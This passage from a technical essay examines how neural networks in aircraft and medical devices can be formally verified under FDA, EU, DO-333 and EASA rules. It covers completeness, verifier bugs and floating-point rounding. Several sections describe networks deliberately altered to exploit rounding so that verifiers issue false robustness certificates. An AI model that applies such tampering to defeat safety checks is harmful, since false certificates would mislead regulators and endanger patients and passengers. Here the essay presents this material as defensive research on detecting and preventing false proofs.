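A proof could serve as evidence that a protective measure works. For example, a maker could prove that an infusion pump never exceeds a maximum rate, whatever the input. That proof would be acceptable evidence under ISO 14971, but so would a convincing set of tests. For learned components, the FDA refers makers to AAMI CR34971, the guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

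### The two European laws

European requirements are more general than the FDA's recommendations but, unlike them, are legally binding. The Medical Device Regulation requires software to be repeatable and reliable and to perform as intended. Manufacturers must develop it according to the *state of the art*, taking account of the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. They must also carry out a clinical evaluation, which assesses the evidence that the device is safe and works in patients.

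The regulation does not mention formal methods, but because it uses the phrase "state of the art", its requirements could change without a new law. If makers of simple controllers routinely formally verified their networks, a notified body could reasonably ask why another maker had not. For now, such proofs are research projects, and a notified body would struggle to argue that they are normal practice.

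Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how the maker measured it. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this.

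Article 15 covers deliberate attacks under cybersecurity and requires makers to take measures against adversarial inputs where appropriate. Robustness proofs are more relevant here than anywhere else in European law, because a proof covers every possible attack within its radius. But the law requires appropriate measures, not proof that no attack can succeed. A hospital could also reduce the danger by controlling who can alter its scans.

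In June 2025, the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) announced official answers to common questions about how the AI Act and the medical device laws apply together. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) explains that most AI devices requiring a notified body count as high-risk under the AI Act, but this does not change their medical device class. A maker can use one quality system and one set of technical documents for both laws, as long as it meets all the requirements of each.

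The European medical device rules and the AI Act require different evidence. Kiwa's *AIB 2025-1 MDCG 2025-6* describes the device rules as requiring tests of clinical performance, safety and effectiveness, while the AI Act adds an evaluation of accuracy and robustness. COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices* notes that the AI Act does not use the term "clinical evaluation". A good clinical study may therefore not be enough in Europe if the maker has never examined what happens when the inputs change. Either tests or proofs can provide that missing evidence.

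GMP Publishing says makers of AI medical devices must comply fully with the AI Act from 2 August 2027, the date in the original law. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the 2027 date may change.

Technical standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 15 leaves out. Once the Commission has cited a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a maker who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. If such a standard required sound verification, many makers would use sound methods even though they could legally choose others. ISO/IEC 24029-2 would be an obvious starting point, but it would need a firmer rule on soundness to have this effect.

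### Tumours and insulin doses

The best argument for relying on statistics is that nobody can define a tumour mathematically. The input set X would be all scans that show a tumour, and as with runway images, no formula picks those out from the pixel values. If such a formula existed, the maker could program it and would not need the network.

The maker has a collection of cases that experts have labelled. The FDA describes a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" and asks makers to report its uncertainty, including how much the clinicians disagree. If two experienced radiologists disagree about one scan in twenty, a proof that the network is always right would have no clear meaning, but a study can measure how well the network agrees with a panel of experts.

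A study can also measure the error rates. A few hundred patients are enough to distinguish 95% sensitivity from 90%, whereas testing cannot establish a failure rate of one in a billion. An imperfect device may still be worth using if doctors miss more tumours without it. Demanding proof that small pixel changes don't alter the output could delay a useful device without improving its diagnoses.

This argument is convincing for diagnosis but much weaker for devices that act on the patient directly. The FDA has separate guidance for *closed-loop* devices, which measure something in the body and adjust treatment automatically. An automated insulin pump reads the patient's glucose from a sensor, calculates a dose and delivers it. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death.

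Some of the safety limits for such a pump are easy to write down. Suppose that a network calculates the dose from the glucose level g, its rate of change d and the amount b of earlier insulin that is still active. One requirement could be that the pump delivers no insulin when glucose is low and not rising. With g in milligrams per decilitre, the verification query might be

X = {(g, d, b): 40 ≤ g ≤ 70, −5 ≤ d ≤ 0, 0 ≤ b ≤ 20} and Y = {0}.

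If the sensor and pump can't report values outside these ranges, X covers every situation to which the requirement applies. Because the network is small and has only three inputs, a verifier has a good chance of determining whether it meets the requirement. Researchers have already tried to verify insulin networks.

Statistics are also less reassuring here because the pump makes so many decisions. At one every five minutes, it makes about 105,000 a year for each patient. If one in a million led to a dangerous dose, 100,000 patients would receive about 10,500 dangerous doses a year. Limiting that to roughly one a year would require a rate of about one in 10 billion. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion decisions without a dangerous dose, or some 285,000 years of use by one patient. This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, but consecutive glucose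 readings are not independent.

A simpler option for the maker, though, is to check the network's output with ordinary code, as with the aircraft steering command. Here the code would set the dose to zero whenever glucose is at or below 70 and not rising. ISO 14971 would treat this code as a protective measure. For limits of this kind, a proof about the network is useful mainly as a second safeguard, or as evidence that the network will not repeatedly trigger the limiter.

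Proof is more useful for requirements that a limiter can't easily enforce. One such requirement is that a patient's glucose stay above a dangerous level for the next several hours, because several doses that are each within the limit can together push it too low. To prove that this never happens, the maker has to combine the network with a mathematical model of how the body absorbs insulin and sugar. If a patient absorbs insulin faster than the model allows, their glucose can fall too low even though the proof is mathematically correct.

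## What completeness means in the standards

Suppose that the maker of the insulin pump tells a reviewer that its evidence is complete. The claim could concern the verifier, the requirements, the data or the verification activities, and the pump might fall short on each:

- The verifier uses only interval bounds, so it cannot prove some properties that are true.
- The requirements limit the dose when glucose is low but set no limit when it is high.
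- All the data come from adults, although the pump is also for children.
- Nobody has carried out a planned check of the converted network.

The maker can fix any one of these gaps without fixing the others. If it switches to branch and bound, it has a complete verifier but still lacks a requirement for high glucose, data from children and one planned check. If it only writes the missing requirement, the requirements are complete, but the verifier may be unable to prove them. Recordings from children would complete the data without adding a requirement or a proof. If it only carries out the outstanding check, it has completed its planned activities but still has too few requirements and too little data.

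| What is complete | What it means | Where aviation guidance asks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | It eventually proves every true property | Nowhere |
| Requirements | Every possible input has a required output | DO-333, when proofs replace structural coverage |
| Data | The data cover the whole ODD | EASA's DM-07 and DM-08 |
| Activities | The developer has done all the verification | EASA's LM-16 and IMP-12 |

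### When a proof can replace structural coverage

Developers who test conventional software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Brown and colleagues write that this *structural coverage* analysis can reveal missing tests, missing requirements and code that never runs. A proof covers every path through the code at once, so it makes no sense to measure which lines it exercised. But proving that the code meets every written requirement doesn't reveal whether any requirements are missing.

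DO-333 therefore replaces structural coverage with four conditions, which Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe:

1. The developer proves each requirement and verifies every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of a sensor's values.
2. The developer shows that the set of requirements is complete.
3. The developer shows that the outputs depend only on the inputs they are supposed to depend on.
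4. Reviewers look for code that no requirement explains. They can't rely on formal analysis for this, because any practical tool would miss some of it.

According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, using proofs on the executable code changes the objectives for checking that the verification was good enough, but not what the developer has to verify about that code.

The completeness condition has two parts. For all input conditions, the developer must specify the required output, and for all outputs, the required input conditions. Suppose that each requirement has the form "if x is in Aᵢ, the output must be in Bᵢ", and that D is the set of all possible inputs. Moy and Ledinot explain that the first part holds if the cases cover everything and do not overlap:

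A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ = D, and Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ = ∅ whenever i ≠ j.

For example, a fuel controller might have to pump 10 to 20 litres a minute when the tank holds less than 100 litres, and nothing when it holds more than 100. These requirements are incomplete because they don't cover a tank that holds exactly 100 litres. A program can find that gap. It can also find most violations of the second part by checking that each case mentions every output, though a person still has to review the result. But no program can tell that the requirements omit a frozen valve if nobody included the valve among the inputs.

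Airbus has met all four conditions for parts of the critical software on the A380, A350 and A400M. Its engineers write the detailed requirements for each small unit of code as logical formulas, and a theorem prover checks that they specify a behaviour for every possible input. The engineers then check by hand that the requirements give a value for each output in each situation. They look for unreachable code in a separate manual review and still run tests when they put the units together.

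The completeness condition is harder to meet for a neural network. A camera network might be required to report the runway's position if the image shows a runway, and otherwise to report that there is none. In ordinary language this requirement covers every image, but no program can check it without a definition of which images show a runway. A narrower requirement that covers only listed photographs doesn't specify the output for any other image, so the developer could earn credit for proving it but still not be allowed to drop structural coverage.

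The original ACAS Xu table lists an advisory for every encounter, so it could serve as a complete set of requirements, unlike the ten properties that researchers tried to verify with Reluplex.

If the developer cannot demonstrate completeness, the draft that Brown and colleagues describe still requires structural coverage analysis. Joyce (2011), in *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C*, adds that this analysis is also required if the developer uses any testing to show that the executable code meets its requirements. The drafting group had concluded that establishing coverage of a software component was practical by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture. Joyce worried that developers might end up doing almost as much testing as before.

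A single test case can reach 100% coverage of a neural network, so this fallback is easy to satisfy but would not reveal a missing requirement.

### Data that cover the design domain

EASA uses "complete" mostly to describe data. Under DM-07, the applicant should verify that the data meet their quality requirements, which include completeness and representativeness. Data are complete if they cover every part of the ODD, and representative if they cover those parts in the same proportions as occur in service.

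Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one approach in 10,000 takes place in freezing fog, a representative sample of 1,000 approaches has about a 90% chance of containing none. The developer can add foggy approaches to make the data more complete, but fog is then too common for the sample to be representative. EASA's description of representative data as sampled "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" doesn't clarify the difference, since uniform sampling would give rare and common conditions equal weight.

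To assess completeness, EASA suggests dividing the range of each ODD parameter into intervals, which cuts the ODD into boxes, and counting the data points in each box. This works when there are few parameters. With ten parameters and five intervals each, there are 5¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 million. Paul and colleagues trained their runway network on 179,327 images, which could fall in at most 2% of that many boxes. The developer could leave out boxes that describe impossible conditions, such as heavy snow at 35 °C.

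Another suggestion is to compress the data into a two- or three-dimensional plot and look for holes. A hole may reveal missing data, but a plot without holes is weak evidence that the data are complete, because the compression may have discarded the feature that would have shown a gap.

The boxes also depend on choosing the right parameters. EASA wants experts to review whether the list of ODD parameters is complete, as well as the parameters' ranges and how they depend on one another. For images, no list is likely to be enough, and EASA concedes that nobody can codify every possible background. Drawing on MLEAP, a European research project, it concludes that developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and considerable expert judgement.

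DM-08 is a final check in which the applicant should reassess the ODD and confirm that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not define the necessary level, so an applicant would have to agree on it with the agency.

### Confirming that verification is complete

Under LM-16, the applicant should confirm that it has finished verifying the trained model. As evidence, EASA anticipates checks that the verification procedures and results are correct, that the applicant has justified any discrepancies, and that every requirement has been verified by some method. The performance evaluation should also cover all pairs of ODD parameters, and the stability work should cover the whole ODD.

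Testers often cover all pairs of parameters to reduce the number of tests. EASA presumably means that every combination of values for any two parameters should appear in at least one test, for instance night with rain and rain with a short runway. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and with five intervals each there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can be enough, compared with 9.8 million to cover every combination of intervals across all ten parameters.

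Testing every pair of conditions takes fewer tests than testing every combination, but it can miss failures that need three conditions at once. A network might handle any two of low sun, a wet runway and worn markings, but fail when all three occur together. Covering every pair is a reasonable minimum for a test plan, but it leaves much of the ODD uncovered.

The item on stability repeats the demand in LM-12, which, taken literally, only a sound proof could meet. EASA repeats the item on pairs under IMP-12, the corresponding objective for the finished component, but omits the item on stability. It still expects the applicant to verify the inference model's stability throughout the ODD.

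### Whether the verifier has to be complete

No aviation or medical rule requires a complete verifier, because a result of "unknown" doesn't lead anyone to believe something false. The developer gets no credit for that result and has to find other evidence.

Insisting on completeness could even encourage the use of unsound tools. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 verification competition, samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones and can report "holds" if those stay within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, but Ladner and colleagues counted only two of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Such a tool would be tempting because it has a good record and gives verdicts where a sound verifier might have to return "unknown", but its "holds" verdicts could not earn credit under DO-333.

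A serious objection is that the rules do demand completeness, without using the word. DO-333 lets proofs replace structural coverage only if the developer proves each requirement completely, and under LM-16 the work on stability has to cover the whole ODD. Suppose a developer splits the input set X into 500 pieces and runs the verifier on each. The requirement holds on X only if it holds on all 500, so a single "unknown" leaves it unproved. If the verifier settled each piece with 99% probability, independently of the others, it would settle all 500 less than 1% of the time.

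Too many "unknown" verdicts can cause an application to fail, but this does not mean that the verifier must be complete. A complete verifier, as researchers define it, can prove every true property given unlimited time. A developer only needs a verdict of "holds" for each property on a fixed list by a deadline, and can use any sound tools to get it.

The aircraft maker Dassault-Aviation used two tools to prove a few hundred assertions about its flight control software, in units that averaged about 50,000 lines of code. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions, and a tool based on logical deduction proved the rest.

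Methods designed for completeness help. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that computes bounds but never splits a problem, settled 1,551. The difference was largest for proofs, where α,β-CROWN returned 1,982 "holds" verdicts and SuperSimple returned 544, although SuperSimple also took part in fewer of the benchmarks.

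### The cost of unsettled queries

A verifier that is complete in theory can still run out of time before reaching a verdict. For one benchmark, a researcher ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers that had been trained to make their robustness easy to prove, using 10,000 test images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of the 60,000 queries (4.99%) timed out. Run one after another, those queries would have taken about 35 days.

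The table gives the results for each network. The allowed change is the number of brightness levels, out of 255, by which every pixel may vary. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are standard collections of small photographs.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Proved robust | Timed out | Misclassified or not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Standard | 66.04% | 6.58% | 27.38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 levels | Wide | 60.28% | 14.33% | 25.39% |
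| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Standard | 35.49% | 1.34% | 63.17% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 64.08% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Standard | 27.81% | 2.36% | 69.83% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 level | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 67.64% |

Timeouts can prevent a manufacturer from telling which of two networks is more robust. In the first two rows, the standard network has more proofs, but the true share of robust images could be between 66.0% and 72.6% for the standard network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wide one.

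For every network, however, far more images failed outright than timed out. They failed because the network misclassified them or a permitted change could alter its answer. A perfect verifier would raise the share of proved images by at most 14 percentage points for the worst-affected network and by less than 7 for the others. These networks would need to be much better before the timeouts could affect whether they were certified for an aircraft or a medical device.

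A developer with unsettled queries can allow more time or split the inputs further, which at least shows where the difficult pieces are. It can try another sound verifier, as Dassault-Aviation did, but each extra tool needs its own evidence of soundness. It can retrain the network to make it easier to verify, but must then repeat all the earlier proofs. Or it can ask for approval over a narrower ODD that leaves out the difficult pieces, if the aircraft can detect when it has left that domain.

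Under DO-333, a developer who tests the unsettled pieces would be mixing proof and testing within one component and would have to return to structural coverage analysis. EASA's guidance is more flexible because LM-16 accepts different verification methods for different requirements, but it has no rule for "unknown" verdicts. An applicant could report 8,567 proofs and no violations without mentioning 1,433 timeouts, so a reviewer should ask for the number of queries, the time limit and the count of each verdict.

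## Whether a proof holds for the network that is deployed

An applicant could report 10,000 verdicts of "holds" and no timeouts, and the network on the aircraft could still violate the property. Soundness can fail in three places:

- The theory: the mathematical argument for the method is wrong, or it does not cover this kind of network.
- The verifier's code: the method is sound, but the program that implements it has a bug.
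- Deployment: the proof is correct for a network that calculates with real numbers, but the product's computer rounds them.

Errors in the theory are the easiest to guard against, because the argument is usually short enough for reviewers or a proof-checking program to verify. Bugs and rounding have both caused well-known tools to produce false proofs.

### Bugs in the verifier's code

A bug that makes a verifier wrongly return "holds" is hard to notice. Researchers mostly check verifiers against each other, but if one tool returns "holds" and no other tool finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou returned "holds" on every query about a set of vision transformers, a type of image network. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with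 an outside solver that Marabou used.

Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark with known answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but classify the surrounding inputs correctly. They then searched for the mistakes, with up to 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each, and kept only the 206 cases that the search missed. A verifier that returns "holds" for any of these cases must have a bug.

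The hidden counterexamples also show that failing to find a counterexample proves little. In the two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified input, on a scale from −1 to 1.

They tested four verifiers, some in more than one version. The counts below follow from the percentages they report.

| Verifier | False "holds" verdicts | Networks affected |
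|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh activations and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None, but it could not run the transformers |
| PyRAT | 0 | None, but it could not run the transformers |

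The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library the tools use to compute bounds. It mishandled *average pooling*, a layer that shrinks an image by averaging small patches of it. The library computed bounds as if the step from one patch to the next always equalled the patch's width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug, and both tools adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, but Zhou and colleagues report no confirmed cause.

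A manufacturer that used NeuralSAT to double-check α,β-CROWN could have received the same false proof twice. A second verifier is useful as a check only if it doesn't share the relevant code with the first.

The 2026 competition included a version of SoundnessBench with two networks and 60 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT answered 27 correctly and received eight. Vibecheck answered 53 correctly and PyRAT 21, both without a penalty. A penalty can result from a false "holds" or an invalid counterexample, and the published scores do not show which occurred, so neither penalized tool necessarily produced a false proof.

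The benchmark may also become less useful as tools get better at searching for counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 of the 60 queries. When a tool finds a counterexample before it attempts a proof, the query doesn't test the part of the program that could wrongly return "holds".

Good competition scores are weak evidence of soundness. On the current vision transformer benchmark, the tool ACT returned "holds" for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received full marks. ACT may be right, but Marabou was in the same position in 2023. The benchmark's designers removed most queries with easy counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers.

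Vibecheck came second overall and had no incorrect results in the main track. Two developers built it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It has a better record than several older verifiers, but an approver would still need a reason to trust its answers on queries that no other tool can settle.

### When a counterexample counts

Running the network on the counterexample is meant to be an easy way to check a "violated" verdict. But the verifier and the program that runs the network may round differently, so they can give different results for an input that only just violates the property.

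Earlier competitions allowed for this with a small tolerance on the constraints. Ladner and colleagues explain that the tolerance could change the claim being checked. Consider again the network whose output y is the absolute value of x. For x between −1 and 1, the claim y ≤ 1 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could submit x = 1.0001, which gives y = 1.0001, as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the claim while another refuted it, and the organisers could have to count both answers as correct.

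Under the 2026 rule, the input must satisfy the original constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running neural networks, and there are three possible results:

1. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any "holds" verdict from another tool.
2. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample does not count against the other tools.
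3. Otherwise, the counterexample is incorrect and the tool loses points.

Suppose the claim is y ≤ 0.7 and a tool calculates an output of 0.70001 for its counterexample, but the organisers' run gives 0.69995. The tool and a competitor that returned "holds" both keep their points.

The organisers call the rule a compromise. It stops the tolerance from turning a true property into a false one, and it doesn't penalise tools for tiny numerical differences. But the organisers' own run also involves rounding, so a borderline counterexample could be valid on their computer and invalid on another. Keeping the software the same makes the results reproducible, but it doesn't settle which computer's result should count. For a product, the relevant computer is the one that will run the network in service.

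### Why the order of a sum matters

Computers usually store a network's values as *floating-point numbers*, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 64-bit format has 53. Just above 2⁵³, it can represent only every second whole number, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of its terms:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

With real numbers, the answer is 1 in both orders. The 32-bit format has only 24 significant bits, so the same thing happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

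Every neuron adds up many products. Fast processors divide this sum among many units, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes together. It can also change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is *theoretically sound* if it meets the usual definition for the network f computed in real numbers. The second kind uses r(x), the set of all outputs that the deployed program could produce for x.

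*Practically sound*: if the verdict is "holds", then r(x) ⊆ Y for every x ∈ X that the computer can represent.

A verifier can allow for all of its own rounding and still prove a property that the deployed program violates. Suppose a program calculates the sum above and the property is that the result is at least 0.5. A verifier using interval bounds might first calculate 2⁵³ − 2⁵³, which is exactly 0, and then add 1. This gives the interval [1, 1], so the verifier returns "holds". That is correct for real numbers, but a deployed program that adds 1 to 2⁵³ first outputs 0 and violates the property.

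If the verifier had also started with 2⁵³ + 1, which it cannot represent, it would have had to enclose that number in the interval [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2]. Subtracting 2⁵³ would leave [0, 2], which contains both possible outputs, so the verdict would be "unknown".

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed output if the verifier follows the order of operations, precision and rounding used in deployment. If the deployed program may add terms in any order, a verifier that picks one order has no such guarantee. Sorting the terms from largest to smallest doesn't solve this. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

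### What happened when researchers tested this

To test verifiers, Szász and colleagues made versions of a digit classifier that behave differently depending on the numerical precision or the order of addition. On the same graphics processor with the same software, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, and 0.11% one at a time.

Szász and colleagues ran eight verifiers on these networks: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. A practically sound verifier should not have proved any of the test images robust. All eight failed on the network that was sensitive to precision and on the hardest of the three that were sensitive to order. All eight passed on the easiest of those three. DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools built on them, RefinePoly and RefineZono, passed on the remaining network, and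 the other four failed. They attribute the passes to luck, since none of the methods guarantees the result.

The hardest network's bad behaviour did not appear in any of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size tested, and would require an unusual order of addition. The researchers still count the verdicts as failures, because a manufacturer can rarely list every order of addition that a complicated system might use.

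Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can invalidate proofs even when nobody has tampered with the network. They trained image classifiers to resist adversarial inputs and used MIPVerify to prove robustness around certain images. They then found altered images within the proved regions that PyTorch, the software running the networks, classified differently. They had adjusted the brightness of the original images until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, so a tiny rounding error could change the answer. They also obtained false proofs from CROWN, a faster and incomplete verifier, but had to alter the network itself to do so.

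Jia and Rinard used PyTorch, which can calculate the same layer in several ways, each with its own pattern of numerical errors. A counterexample for one might not work on another. A manufacturer that tests only its development software can therefore miss errors that appear in the product.

These attacks don't show how much rounding matters when the manufacturer is honest. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, studied a certifier that calculates with exact fractions and that others had formally verified. Its theory and code were about as trustworthy as possible, but it assumed that the network also used exact arithmetic.

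Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary image classifiers tested, but only at extremely small radii, from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in the 32-bit format. The search found none at the radii that researchers normally use for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3. In the 16-bit format, however, some false certificates had radii of almost 0.01, so rounding could be a more practical problem on small devices that use fewer digits.

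The results were worse when someone had tampered with the weights. One altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the normal radius, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. For altered versions of the other two networks, Murray refuted 204 and 370. These are minimum figures, because the search could have missed others.

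An honest manufacturer's proof will probably still hold for most inputs when the network's arithmetic is rounded, but neither a good test score nor a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can confirm this. A company that buys a trained network from a supplier has more reason to worry, because a verifier that ignores rounding gives almost the same results for an honest network as for one designed to exploit rounding errors.

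### Adding a margin for rounding

The most direct remedy is to prove a slightly stronger property. Suppose a requirement is y ≤ 1.5 and the deployed output never differs from the real-number output by more than δ. A proof that the real-number output is at most 1.5 − δ also covers the deployed program. The difficulty is finding a δ that holds for every input in X but is small enough for the stronger property to be true.

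Murray does this for classifiers. The *margin* m is the amount by which the winning class's score exceeds that of a rival. The certifier also needs a number L that limits how quickly this margin can shrink as the input changes. In real arithmetic, a change of size ε can reduce the margin by at most Lε, so the answer is safe if m is larger than Lε. Murray's check subtracts two more terms:

m − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

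E₁ bounds the effect of rounding at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within the radius. Both are needed because m comes from the rounded network, L applies only in real arithmetic, and the conclusion has to hold for the rounded network. If m = 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the real-number check passes with 0.5 to spare. The stricter check also passes if E₁ and E₂ are 0.1 each, but fails if they are 0.3 each.

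This reduces the number of inputs that can be certified. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for four of Murray's six networks, all running in the 32-bit format. For the last column, Murray tightened the bounds by comparing each network with a 64-bit run before deployment.

| Data | Ignoring rounding | With rounding margins | With measured margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
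| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The margins were too small to reduce the number of inputs certified in the 64-bit format, but so large in the 16-bit format that the method certified none. The check takes a few milliseconds per input, and it rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

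The rounding bounds hold regardless of the order in which the computer adds a neuron's products, so they address the main problem Szász and colleagues raised. But they depend on standard rounding rules, and they cover only fully connected networks whose activation functions, such as ReLU, add no rounding error. Some graphics libraries use shortcuts that change the multiplications as well as the order of addition, and these shortcuts would need a separate analysis.

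Murray has also checked the theory with Rocq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, but the Rocq version of the proof assumes one fixed order of addition. The certifier greatly reduces the risk from deployment, but it could still have a bug because nobody has formally verified its roughly 2,000 lines of Python.

Other tools have more difficulty accounting for rounding. GPUPoly has a mode for 32-bit networks, but on four of the five image networks in Murray's comparison it proved robustness for at most 0.02% of the test images. A manufacturer should also ask what "floating-point sound" means for a given tool. PyRAT's developers described it this way without restriction in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, but limited the claim to ordinary processors in the 2026 report. Murray lists PyRAT's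 method as a remedy for rounding inside the verifier, and such a remedy does not by itself cover rounding in the deployed network.

### Fixing the arithmetic

A manufacturer can also make the program predictable by having it always add in the same order and with the same precision, so that a verifier can follow exactly the same steps. Szász and colleagues see this as a great advantage, but the verifier then has to know every detail of the product's arithmetic. A new compiler, library or processor could change the order and invalidate the proof. The manufacturer may also lose some of the speed gained by dividing sums among many processing units.

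The most literal version of this approach is to translate the network into a conventional program and verify that program, including its rounding. General program verifiers can do this in principle, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they still perform poorly. Of 912 tasks, ESBMC in its basic configuration settled 162 correctly and made no mistakes, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC settled 371 correctly but wrongly reported a violation on 121. PeSCo wrongly reported that the property held on between 10 and 27 tasks, depending on its configuration.

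*Fixed-point arithmetic* avoids the problem with the order of addition. The computer stores every value as a whole number of small steps, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as no total is too large for the computer to store. Multiplication still needs rounding, but with steps of 1/256, rounding to the nearest step changes a product by at most 1/512. A neuron that adds 100 rounded products could be wrong by almost 0.2. If the hardware keeps the exact products and rounds only the total, the error is at most about 0.002.

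Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a way to make verification practically sound, and Jia and Rinard suggest *quantised* networks, which store their values with only a few bits, for the same reason. But quantising changes the weights and may make the network less accurate. A proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the quantised one, so the manufacturer should verify the version it will deploy. Some verifiers compare a network with its quantised version, but Murray notes that they assume real arithmetic for both. They would therefore miss any further errors from rounding during the calculation.

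### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Margins and fixed arithmetic do not protect against bugs in the verifier. To guard against these, the verifier can write out its proof for a smaller program to check. The same principle applies to Kind 2, the model checker in the Rockwell Collins study. A proof about a neural network can be quite simple. For the absolute-value network, the proof that y ≤ 1.5 could consist of the linear upper bounds on its two neurons.

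The checker confirms that each bound lies on or above the ReLU's graph over the allowed range, then adds the two bounds with exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the bounds. If the verifier used branch and bound, the proof must also list all the pieces. The checker then has to confirm that the pieces cover the whole input set and that the argument works on each one, which takes a million checks for a proof with a million pieces.

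A proof checker could have caught the pooling bug, but only if its own description of a pooling layer was correct. The checker is small enough to verify formally, unlike a verifier that uses graphics processors and commercial solvers. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for all "holds" verdicts as a long-term goal of the competition, so manufacturers can't yet expect them from every leading tool.

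A formally checked proof can still apply to a different network from the one deployed. The certifier that Murray refuted was formally verified, but it failed because its theorem assumed exact arithmetic. The checked theorem must account for the product's rounding, or a separate proof must show that the rounding error stays within the margin.

### What would satisfy an approver

For an aircraft, the best case combines several of these remedies. The manufacturer would fix the processor, number format and order of operations, and prove the property with a margin for rounding. The verifier would write out its proof for a small checker, which the manufacturer could qualify instead of the verifier. This matches DO-333's requirement that developers justify their assumptions about the target computer. The applicant could also use the rounding bound to justify the tolerance for comparing the trained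 and converted models under EASA's objective IMP-06.

Fixed-point arithmetic could replace the floating-point margin if the quantised network is accurate enough. It would especially suit a small controller, because an approver could follow the error calculation by hand. Deterministic hardware alone should not be enough, because it only makes the program repeatable. If the verifier used a different order of operations or precision, the program could repeat the same violation on every run.

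A medical app may have to run on many kinds of phone, and hospital software on whatever graphics processors the hospital owns. Their makers can't easily fix the order of operations, so they would need either a margin that covers every order or a claim limited to the hardware they have analysed. They would also have to check that each software library follows the rounding rules in the proof. Murray ran the networks without TensorFlow, a widely used library, because its 32-bit calculations replace some extremely small numbers with zero, which breaks the rules the main proof assumes.

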